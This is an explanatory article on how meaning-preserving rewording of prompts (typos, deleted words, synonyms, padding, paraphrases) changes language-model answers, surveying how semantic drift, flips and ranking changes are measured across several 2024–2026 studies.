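# How rewording a prompt changes what a language model says, and how the change is measured and reduced

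## What is a meaning-preserving change to a prompt, and what is semantic drift?

A prompt perturbation is a change to the text given to a language model, such as a typo, a missing word, a synonym or a paraphrase. Many perturbations are meaning-preserving, so the prompt still asks for the same thing. A person asked to "Sumarise this letter" would write the same summary if the word were spelled correctly, but a language model may name a different drug, report a different number or reach another conclusion. Semantic drift is the difference in meaning between the answers to the original and perturbed prompts.

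Such a difference counts against the model only if the edit preserved the prompt's meaning, so that the question and its correct answer stay the same. If the edit changed the question, a different answer may be correct. How reliable the test is therefore depends on how researchers define "the same meaning" and how carefully they check for it.

### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed list. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

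The prompt is the whole text the model receives before it answers, including the instruction ("Summarise this note") and any material the instruction refers to. A perturbation can change either the instruction or the material. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, for instance, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) perturb the articles that the model has to summarise.

A small error that a reader barely notices can change a model's input considerably, because the input consists of tokens. A common word is often a single token, while its misspelling may split into several tokens that rarely occur together. In *perturber*, a software catalogue of such edits, Tran (2026) describes them all as changing the token sequence while the text looks unchanged to a person.

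The two main ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens (temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding). Because sampling can give different answers to the same prompt, it is harder to tell whether rewording caused a difference.

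Inside the model, every token has a hidden state at each layer of the computation. This is a vector, a long list of numbers, that reflects the token and its context. An embedding is likewise a vector, but usually one that stands for a whole sentence or document, and embedding models aim to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

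cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and large models have billions of them. A LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) makes this much cheaper. The original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only two thin matrices, A and B, which together supply a correction:

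W = W₀ + BAᵀ

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B each have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Li and colleagues use such adapters to train models that are less sensitive to wording.

### Four changes to one medical note

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a short note in one sentence. The table shows the note and four perturbed versions of it.

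| Version | Text of the note |
|---|---|
| Original | Mrs Lee had a heart attack in 2019. She is not taking aspirin. Her blood pressure today was high. |
| Typo | Mrs Lee had a haert attack in 2019. She is not taking asprin. Her blood pressure today was high. |
| Deletion | Mrs Lee had heart attack in 2019. She not taking aspirin. Blood pressure today high. |
| Synonym | Mrs Lee had a myocardial infarction in 2019. She is not taking aspirin. Her blood pressure today was raised. |
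| Paraphrase | Blood pressure was high today in Mrs Lee, who had a heart attack in 2019 and is not on aspirin. |

A clinician would take the same facts from all five. Li and colleagues test summarisers with edits of these kinds. In one test condition, they both swap characters within words and delete a subset of words. In another, they replace selected words with synonyms, and in a third, a separate model paraphrases the text.

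Other researchers include more kinds of change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a framework that applies perturbations to existing benchmarks, includes split and merged words, stray spaces, and quotation marks or blank lines added at either end of the prompt. It also includes adding text that isn't part of the task, such as a persona or an emotional appeal. Tran lists 68 edits in 11 families, some as small as replacing American spelling with British or changing the comma in "1,000".

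Edits with the same name can change a prompt by very different amounts. In Brittlebench's default settings, each word has a 0.5 probability of receiving a typo, which would damage about half the words in the note about Mrs Lee, far more than a single accidental typo would. Tran similarly complains that "typos" may mean different edits in different studies, which makes their results hard to compare.

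### Drift, consistency and correctness

A model f answers the original prompt x with the clean output y = f(x), and the perturbed prompt x′ with the perturbed output y′ = f(x′). Semantic drift is the difference in meaning between y and y′.

Suppose the clean output for the note is "Mrs Lee, who had a heart attack in 2019 and does not take aspirin, has high blood pressure." After the typo, the model writes "Mrs Lee, who had a heart attack in 2019 and takes aspirin, has high blood pressure." The sentence is nearly the same, but a doctor who relied on it would be wrong about her medication. If the model had instead written "High blood pressure today; previous heart attack (2019); not on aspirin," the meaning would be the same even though almost all the wording had changed. Li and colleagues are concerned with the first case, in which an answer stays similar overall while an entity, a relation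 or the conclusion changes.

Drift is a difference between two outputs, and measuring it does not show whether either output is right. If the model wrote that Mrs Lee takes aspirin in response to both versions of the note, there would be no drift on that point, but the answer would still be false. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, separates consistency between answers from correctness for this reason. A model that repeats one wrong answer across every wording and a model that gives a new wrong answer each time both score zero on accuracy, although the second is far more sensitive to wording.

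Where a question has a short final answer, researchers often count flips. A flip is a change of the final answer, or of its correctness, after a meaning-preserving perturbation. Definitions vary in breadth. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics problems, counts a flip only when the model solves the original problem and fails the perturbed one:

flip(q, q′) = 1[f(q) = a\*] · 1[f(q′) ≠ a\*]

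Here q and q′ are the two versions of the problem, a\* is the correct answer, and each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This count leaves out cases where a wrong answer becomes right or changes to a different wrong answer, so it measures harm to accuracy but only part of the inconsistency.

### Three standards for "the same meaning"

Researchers differ on what makes an edit meaning-preserving. Romanou and colleagues use a task-based standard, under which an edit preserves meaning if the gold answer (the answer the benchmark records as correct) stays the same and the prompt keeps all the information needed to reach it. The edit may change the prompt's style or formality.

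Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, use truth conditions, the circumstances under which a sentence is true, to judge whether a rewording preserves meaning. "Mrs Lee had a heart attack" and "Mrs Lee had a myocardial infarction" are true in the same circumstances, so one can replace the other. Chatterjee and colleagues instead consider the user's intent, calling two prompts "intent-aligned" if they are designed to elicit responses based on "the same underlying goal, intent or meaning", even if the wording or template differs or one contains minor spelling errors.

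The three standards give the same result for most edits in the table, but they can differ on harder cases. The clearest example is deleting "not". "She is taking aspirin" is true precisely when the original sentence is false, so the edit fails on truth conditions. Under the gold-answer standard, the edit fails if the prompt asks whether Mrs Lee takes aspirin, because it removes the information needed, but passes if the prompt asks for the year of her heart attack, because the gold answer is still 2019. The result under the intent standard is unclear, because the edit changes the meaning of the text but not the doctor's goal, and the definition joins goal and meaning with "or". Tool builders tend to avoid the problem. For example, when Tran's software deletes stop words (common function words such as "the" and "of"), it keeps question words, negations and words that carry logic.

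A typo that forms another word is harder to classify when nothing in the sentence marks it as an error. If a doctor's note should read "She is not taking aspirin", one wrong letter can turn it into "She is now taking aspirin". The doctor meant the same thing in both prompts, but no reader could tell that from the second, and it would be odd to fault a model for taking it literally. In "Their going to the store", one of Tran's test sentences, the grammar exposes the slip and anyone can repair it. Tran's catalogue includes swaps like this (their/there, to/too) as natural user errors. The useful test is whether a competent reader can tell from the text what the writer meant.

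In technical fields, replacing a term with a near-synonym can change a prompt's meaning. A thesaurus might list "cardiac arrest" as a synonym for "heart attack", but in a heart attack the blood supply to part of the heart muscle is blocked, while in cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping. Swapping the terms changes the prompt's truth conditions and the correct answer to any question about the diagnosis.

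Meaning can easily drift even with precautions. Kostić and colleagues instructed a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to substitute synonyms while preserving meaning and specialist terminology. In a test question about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, the model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The letter of the correct answer stayed the same, and a reader can probably still guess it, but the option no longer contains the name of Maslow's theory. A model that gets the rewritten question wrong may do so because that name is missing, which is a less serious failure than misunderstanding an ordinary synonym. Their separate procedure for changing sentence structure carries less of this risk because it leaves the vocabulary largely alone. A parser identifies the subject, object and other parts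 of the sentence, and the language model then applies a named transformation only where fixed conditions hold.

Some edits change a prompt's truth conditions, and so fail that standard, but don't affect the correct answer. In 341 of its 677 problem pairs, *Fragile Reasoning* replaces the characters' names. A sentence about a different person has different truth conditions, but the answer to the problem stays the same. In the other 336 pairs, it changes number formats, such as "60%" to "60 percent", which satisfies all three standards.

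No single standard suits every task. For a benchmark question with one recorded answer, the gold-answer standard is the easiest to apply and permits harmless name changes. For a summarization task it is too weak, because there is rarely one correct summary and any fact in the source may belong in it, so it is safer to require that the whole text keep its truth conditions. Judging whether a typo preserves meaning still requires some appeal to intent, because a misspelt sentence has definite truth conditions only after a reader has worked out which words the writer meant.

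### Checking that the meaning survived

If no one checks that an edit preserves meaning, a fault in the test can look like a fault in the model. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested how consistently a language model marks student answers after automatic edits to their text. Synonym substitution made the marks least reliable. Some of the examples examined closely were correct answers that the model marked wrong after substitution had changed their meaning or broken their grammar. The lower mark was defensible in these cases because the edit had changed the answer.

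The most direct check is to show people both versions and ask whether the meaning is the same. People do not always agree, so researchers report a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed rate of agreement is pₒ, and the rate expected by chance is pₑ. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators labelled 150 examples for equivalence in meaning between two prompts and for hallucinations, meaning unsupported statements, in the answers. They agreed less on equivalence, with a kappa of 0.634, than on hallucinations, with a kappa of 0.792.

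Human labels are slow to collect, so many studies use a language-model judge, which receives both texts and a written rubric. In the same 150 examples, the judge's agreement with the two annotators on equivalence was 0.680 and 0.639, about the level at which they agreed with each other. This is respectable, but because the annotators did not fully agree on which texts were equivalent, the judge's labels do not settle the question either. The judge may also be sensitive to the typos it has to assess, since it is itself a language model.

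Natural language inference is a more structured test. A model classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two texts that entail each other have the same truth conditions. "She is not taking aspirin" and "She is now taking aspirin" contradict each other. "Mrs Lee had a heart attack in 2019" entails "Mrs Lee had a heart attack", but the reverse does not hold, so testing in both directions reveals the missing year. The method works well for paraphrases and synonyms but less well for typos, because the classifier must first interpret the misspelling.

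All of these checks can give a yes or a no, but preservation can also be a matter of degree. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3, on which an annotator rated 96 edits to questions and 96 edits to written-out reasoning. The study also proposes three automatic measures of the same quantity: the cosine distance between embeddings, a judge with the same rubric, and the change in surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability given the text before it). A score of 0 does not guarantee equivalence, because it covers both edits that preserve meaning and edits too slight to interfere with the reasoning.

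Brittlebench has one of the more thorough validations of whether edits preserve meaning. Romanou and colleagues focused on the four word-level edits most likely to do damage: typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. Three expert annotators labelled 35 examples for each combination of edit and benchmark, or 840 across six benchmarks. They first decided whether the edit had changed or removed crucial information, so that the question no longer reliably led to the same gold answer. If it had, they assigned the damage to one of three categories: negations and logical keywords, mathematical symbols and formulas, or scientific constants and keywords. GPT-5 judged 100 examples per combination, 2,400 in total, using the same protocol.

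The judge found five failures, so 99.8% of judged cases kept all crucial information. The failures followed a pattern in which splitting the words in "greater than" could alter the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" could make a relation between quantities ambiguous.

The 99.8% preservation rate is the judge's figure, and the annotators appear to have been stricter. Their labels matched the judge's in 94.0% of cases. Since the judge flagged only five cases in 2,400, most of the remaining 6% were presumably cases where the annotators saw damage and the judge did not. The annotators agreed with each other in 89.2% of cases, which also suggests they were stricter, since two people can only disagree if at least one of them saw a problem. The actual preservation rate may be around 94%, but this is a rough inference that assumes the judge was as lenient on the annotators' examples as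 on the rest. Word-level edits in Brittlebench lowered most models' accuracy by several percentage points, and damaged questions could account for part of that drop.

Romanou and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and perturbed prompts, excluding paraphrases. This is weaker support because two texts can have very similar embeddings but differ by a crucial word. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three annotators rated them on a five-point scale, with about 98% of ratings in the top two grades. GPT-4o also rated its own paraphrases and matched the rounded human average 83.3% of the time, but the human ratings are better evidence.

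Tran obtained a much lower figure for word-level edits. A Llama-3.3-70B judge rated only 74% of them as having the same meaning, compared with 100% of changes to formatting and padding. The test used just six input texts, and Tran presents it as a demonstration, not a ranking of edits. Tran's edits also included swaps of easily confused words, which Brittlebench does not use. The judging criteria differed too, since Tran's judge decided whether two texts meant the same, while Brittlebench's decided whether a question could still lead to its recorded answer. An edit can easily fail the first test and pass the second.

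## How often does rewording change whether the answer is right?

The simplest way to measure the effect of an edit is to run a benchmark with the original questions and again with edited versions, then compare the scores. If the edits preserve meaning, the recorded answers still apply and accuracy should stay the same. For models released up to 2025, typos and missing words commonly lower accuracy by several percentage points, while a fluent paraphrase often lowers it by less than one. But part of the measured drop comes from how researchers score answers, and the overall score can stay steady even when many individual answers change.

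### Accuracy on Brittlebench

The broadest of these tests is Brittlebench, a Meta project that Romanou and colleagues revised in October 2026. The main results cover two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. GPT-5 ran in a "minimal" thinking mode, with little reasoning before it answered, so its scores understate what it can do.

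The models answered six sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models could reason in writing first, but they had to put the letter of their final answer in a marked field, and the software scored only that field.

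The table gives each model's accuracy on the unedited questions and how many points it lost under each group of edits. Padding covers the quotation marks, spaces and blank lines added at both ends of the prompt, and augmentation covers added text such as personas.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
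| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Each figure is the drop under the worst edit in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The word-level group contains six edits, and the most harmful one differs by model. For GPT-5 it is typos, which lower the score by 9.32 points. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is inserted runs of up to ten spaces, which lower the score by 6.49 points, compared with 4.28 for typos, 4.56 for deleted stop words and 0.19 for extra spaces around punctuation. The worst case overstates the effect of a typical edit. Averaged over all six word-level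 edits, the loss is about 3.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.5 for GPT-5. Even these averages reflect heavily damaged prompts, because Brittlebench's default typo rate is high.

The size of the loss also depends on the benchmark. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the word-level drop runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-5's drop is larger.

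Paraphrases did little harm to most models, and all three kinds raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewriting may have made the questions more uniform and easier to follow. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.66 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 12.4. It also lost at least 3.5 points on every other edit outside the padding group, even extra spaces around punctuation, which barely lowered the accuracy of most other models. Because GPT-5's losses were so similar across edits, they may have a cause other than the edits themselves, but this is hard to tell from a single run per prompt.

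The largest losses come from padding. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, the drop of about 21% given in the study's summary. Tran cites the same study for a maximum drop of 12%, but the October revision replaced that figure. When the prompt also included a few worked examples (few-shot prompting), the same padding cut accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is below the 20 to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. The most likely explanation is that many of the model's responses had no readable letter in the answer field.

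More edits usually do more harm. As Romanou and colleagues added typos to the prompts of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell fairly steadily. It fell more sharply as they added quotation marks, but spaces and blank lines had little effect. They also tested pairs of edits on one model, Qwen3-8B, using MMLU. Most pairs lowered accuracy more than either edit alone, some by about 45%, and reversing the order of the two edits could change the result considerably. The results for pairs may not generalise, because they come from a single 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, but real prompts often contain several flaws at once.

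Two further benchmarks required longer answers. On HumanEval, where the model completes short computer programs, word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their code, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run even though the logic is right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, whereas Llama 3.3 70B gained 11.8 points from augmentation. A persona or an emotional appeal seems unlikely to improve arithmetic that much, so the added text may instead have changed how the model laid out its answers, and therefore how many the software could read.

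### How much of the variation comes from wording?

A drop in average accuracy does not show whether a model fails the same questions every time or different questions under different wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a variance decomposition. For each question i, let pᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model answers correctly, and let p̄ be the average of these shares over all questions. The total variance of the right-or-wrong marks is then D + P, where

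D = average over questions of (pᵢ − p̄)²

P = average over questions of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

D is the item variance, which is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. P is the prompt variance, which is large when the model answers the same question correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. The brittleness score, P / (D + P), is the share of the total that comes from wording.

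Suppose a model answers two questions, each in four wordings. It gets the first right in all four wordings and the second right in two, so its shares of correct answers are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75.

D = [(1 − 0.75)² + (0.5 − 0.75)²] / 2 = 0.0625

P = [1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5] / 2 = 0.125

Brittleness = 0.125 / (0.0625 + 0.125) = 2/3

If the model had got the second question wrong all four times, its accuracy would be 50% instead of 75%, but P and its brittleness would both be 0.

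Wording accounted for roughly half the variance for most of the open-weight models, and the larger ones had no clear advantage. The two commercial models had less total variance, and wording accounted for more than about a quarter of it. Wording contributed over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty was the main source of variance on the other four benchmarks.

A brittleness score measures wording's share of the variance, so it can be high even when rewording changes few answers. If a model answers 99 questions correctly under all four wordings and a hundredth under three of the four, it has made one mistake in 400 answers. Its brittleness is still 0.75, higher than in the example above, because there is hardly any item variance. Romanou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the high brittleness scores of MMLU and GPQA. They say many models now have a similar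 grasp of the material, so sensitivity to wording accounts for more of the remaining differences.

Harsher edits would raise P for every model, so P is comparable only between models tested on the same edits. Because each prompt was run only once, P also includes any random variation between runs, which makes it an upper limit on the effect of wording.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and the number of typos

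Paraphrasing usually changes vocabulary and grammar together. Kostić and colleagues tested the two changes separately by giving 23 models two versions of each benchmark, one with synonyms substituted and one with the sentences restructured. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, and restructuring lowered them by 1.64. The drop from synonyms was statistically significant for 22 of the 23 models.

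The gap was narrower on the other two benchmarks. In SQuAD, a model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the F1 score measures the word overlap between its answer and the recorded one. Synonyms lowered F1 by 3.38 points and restructuring lowered it by 2.72. On AMEGA, a set of clinical cases marked out of 50 against medical guidelines, synonyms lowered the score by 1.25 marks and restructuring by 0.54.

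The MMLU result is hard to reconcile with Brittlebench, which also has a vocabulary-only paraphrase condition. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by 0.83 points in that condition, averaged over six benchmarks, but by 9.3 points on MMLU with the synonyms of Kostić and colleagues. The most obvious difference is that Brittlebench paraphrased only the question, while Kostić and colleagues also rewrote the answer options, changing "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", for example. They report no human check that the rewritten items kept their meaning. On SQuAD, where they protected the words of the correct answer from editing, the loss was less than half as large as on MMLU. The tasks differ in other ways, but the 7.72-point loss probably includes a good deal of damage to technical terms and so overstates the effect of ordinary synonyms.

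Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to rewording. On MMLU, model size correlated strongly with the accuracy lost when words were replaced with synonyms (r = 0.84). This must be partly because a model that starts near the level of guessing has little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 25.7% on the original questions and lost only 0.9 points. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less (r = −0.47 and −0.67).

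How much a few typos matter is a separate question, and Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, give the clearest answer to it. They tested 12 open-weight models, from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on questions in which they had altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. One version contained typing errors, another had letters removed and a third had letters doubled. Their scores for individual models give these average losses on MMLU, in percentage points:

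| Edit | 10% of words | 30% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Letters removed | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Letters doubled | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

An error in one word out of ten is closer to what a careless typist produces, and it lowers these models' scores by between one and two points on average. Individual models differ widely from these averages. With typing errors in half the words, Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6 points and Gemma 7B lost 3.4. Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models lose more because they were trained largely on synthetic and filtered text, which contains few errors, but they did not test this.

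Kodavali and Singh found no clear trend on GPQA. Several of the models scored close to 25% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, so typos could not lower their accuracy much. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Gemma 2 2B rose from 7.4% to 22.2% when a tenth of the words had typos. Typos don't add knowledge, and the original score was below the 10% expected from guessing, which points to a fault in how the original questions were scored. Kodavali and Singh nevertheless count the rise as robustness.

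### Changes in model rankings

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, and for that purpose the ranking matters more than the scores. Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. This figure includes any change, even a swap between two models with nearly equal scores.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 when they are identical, and swapping two neighbours in a list of six lowers it to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, the correlation averaged 0.82 with typos, equivalent to about three such swaps. Padding with quotation marks gave 0.67, and padding with blank lines gave 0.63. The rankings changed less with worked examples, and the average for typos rose to 0.95.

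Model rankings changed less in the study by Kostić and colleagues, which measured the change with Kendall's τ. This statistic falls as more pairs of models change order, and 23 models make 253 pairs. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 after synonym substitution, so only two or three pairs changed order despite the large fall in scores. On AMEGA, τ was 0.89, which means about 14 pairs changed order. The models' MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, and when scores are that far apart, the order stays mostly the same even if every model loses several points. Rewording is therefore most likely to mislead someone choosing between models with similar scores.

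### The case that scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the tests rather than the models. Developers train chat models on instructions in many formats, so it would be surprising if a new format affected them badly. The paper suggests that a model often gives the same correct answer in a different form, which a rigid scoring rule marks as wrong.

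The rule they criticise for multiple-choice questions is log-likelihood scoring. Software computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model never writes an answer. This can fail when the prompt invites a different kind of continuation. If a prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", for example, the most probable next word is "I", and the probabilities of the bare options may be a poor guide to which one the model would choose. Rules for written answers can be just as strict. A scorer that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the recorded answer is "50 years".

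To test the idea, Hua and colleagues wrote 12 prompt templates for each type of task. The templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. Seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each written response matched the recorded answer. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the responses, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the lowest log-likelihood scores evidently did not reflect what the model knew.

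Several checks support their case:

- GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave almost the same averages and spreads on ARC-Challenge.
- On MATH, a set of competition problems, software that recognises equivalent formulas gave results as stable as the judge's, so a rule-based scorer can work if it is flexible enough.
- The spread also shrank for older models. For Llama 2 7B it fell from 0.141 to 0.018, which suggests that the stability is not a recent achievement of training.
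- Three students marked a sample of the answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's (Cohen's kappa 0.92 over all six benchmarks, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories).

This is strong evidence against log-likelihood scoring as a measure of sensitivity to templates. It also helps explain odd results in the other studies, such as the below-chance scores in Brittlebench and LANTERN. Models in Brittlebench write out their answers, but a correct letter outside the answer field counts as wrong, so the smaller models' large losses from padding are especially suspect.

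The SQuAD results of Kostić and colleagues allow a rough test of the same idea, because they scored the same answers in three ways. Synonyms lowered the 23 models' average score by 4.2 points when the answer had to match the recorded one exactly, by 3.4 when partial overlap earned credit, and by 1.8 under a measure of semantic similarity. The drop was therefore less than half as large under the most forgiving measure as under the strictest. Some of that reduction is automatic, because a similarity measure also gives wrong answers considerable credit, and nearly all the models scored above 84 on it before the rewording.

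Hua and colleagues varied templates but did not test typos, deleted words or synonyms within the questions, so their argument covers less than its title suggests. A model that misreads a misspelt word and picks the wrong option is wrong under any scoring method. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower after word-level changes. That drop is hard to attribute to the answer field, because padding with spaces or blank lines slightly raised the model's score.

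Scoring with a judge also stabilizes model rankings less than it first appears. On GPQA, the average correlation between rankings of the same four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.15 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.50 with the judge. The judge's higher figure of 0.90 includes three commercial models that were left out of the log-likelihood figure. Finally, a judge's verdicts may depend on the wording of its own instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides a benchmark for measuring this sensitivity.

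### Flips behind a stable average

Rewording a prompt can change whether many individual answers are right without changing the model's average accuracy. Suppose that on a 100-question test, rewording makes a model miss 10 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answer 10 it had missed. Its accuracy stays the same, although 20 answers have changed between right and wrong. Such changes can be detected using Hua and colleagues' human labels, but not from the standard deviations they report.

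For each benchmark, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 88% of questions were marked the same way, right or wrong, under every template. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 66% on NarrativeQA. On GPQA it was 52%, so for 24 of the 50 questions, whether Gemma 2 9B was right depended on the template. Hua and colleagues cite these results as evidence that templates barely affect correctness, but the GPQA figure is weak support for that claim.

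On the other hand, unanimity among 12 templates is a demanding standard, since one stray answer is enough to break it. Someone who rewords a question once will want to know how often two templates disagree. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, gives an estimate if each template counts as a rater. On GPQA it was 0.67. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the rate of disagreement between two randomly chosen templates:

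1 − pₒ = (1 − κ)(1 − pₑ)

With only two possible verdicts, right or wrong, the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is never below 0.5. The disagreement on GPQA is therefore at most 0.33 × 0.5, or about 16%. By the same formula, it would be roughly 4% on ARC-Challenge if the sampled questions were about as easy for the model as the full set. These effects are far smaller than log-likelihood scoring suggested, but several times larger than the half-point standard deviation of the average on ARC-Challenge would suggest. The GPQA estimate is rough because it is based on fifty questions and one 9-billion-parameter model, and it leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

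### Models released in 2026

All the detailed results so far come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and both commercial models in Brittlebench now have successors. Tests of newer models exist, but they are either small or aimed at a different problem.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4, the latter with reasoning switched off and with it set to high. It applies two kinds of typo to 100 questions from each dataset. In one condition, GPT-4o worked through GSM8K problems step by step, and typos cut its accuracy from 90% to 70%. A sample of 100 is large enough to detect a change of that size but too small to measure the losses of a few points typical of Brittlebench, because at 80% accuracy the standard error of a single score is four points.

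*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) covers eight recent models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each works as an agent on a scientific task that takes many turns, and the main test introduces one perturbation partway through. Every condition runs three times, which reduces the effect of chance somewhat compared with Brittlebench's single runs. But an agent may recover after the perturbation or compound the error, so the outcome does not show how often the same model would change its answer to a single reworded question.

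## Which parts of a longer answer change?

A benchmark usually marks an answer as right or wrong, but a summary or a piece of medical advice makes several claims. Rewording the prompt may change only some of them. Li and colleagues argue that the damage from rewording is usually concentrated in a few critical segments, such as clauses or sentences, and their segment-level training method, S²R², is based on this claim. There is fair evidence that the damage is uneven, but much less evidence that it falls mainly on the most important parts of an answer.

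### Four kinds of change

Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of the note about Mrs Lee and a recommendation. The clean output is "Mrs Lee had a heart attack in 2019. She does not take aspirin. Her blood pressure was high today. She needs a follow-up visit this week." After a typo in the prompt, the answer could change in any of these ways:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | "She is not on aspirin" replaces "She does not take aspirin." |
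| Omission | The sentence about aspirin is missing. |
| Substitution | The heart attack happened in 2016, not 2019. |
| Reversed conclusion | "She does not need a follow-up visit this week." |

Harmless rewording is not semantic drift, but the other three are. An omission is hard to notice without the clean output, because every remaining sentence can still be true. One error can also lead to another, because a model writes its answer in order. Leaving out the aspirin, for example, may make it more likely to advise against a visit. A count of changed segments would then include two changes that had the same cause.

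### The evidence for concentrated damage

An average drift score cannot show whether damage is concentrated in a few segments. A ten-segment answer averages 0.1 if every segment scores 0.1, or if nine score 0 and one scores 1. Li and colleagues compute segment scores during training but do not report how they are distributed. They say they observed uneven damage, but in their tests they score each summary as a whole.

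The output edit rate, one of those measures, is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the summary of the original article into the summary of the edited one, adjusted for length. Li and colleagues tested BART-base, a small summarisation model, on news articles after training it with SMART, an earlier method for reducing sensitivity to edits to the input. The edit rate was 0.14 after typos and deletions, the same after synonym replacement, and 0.88 after paraphrasing. Small edits therefore left most of the summary's wording in place, but paraphrasing the article changed nearly all of it. With R3F, another training method, the rate after typos and deletions was 0.75, so even small edits can lead to extensive rewriting.

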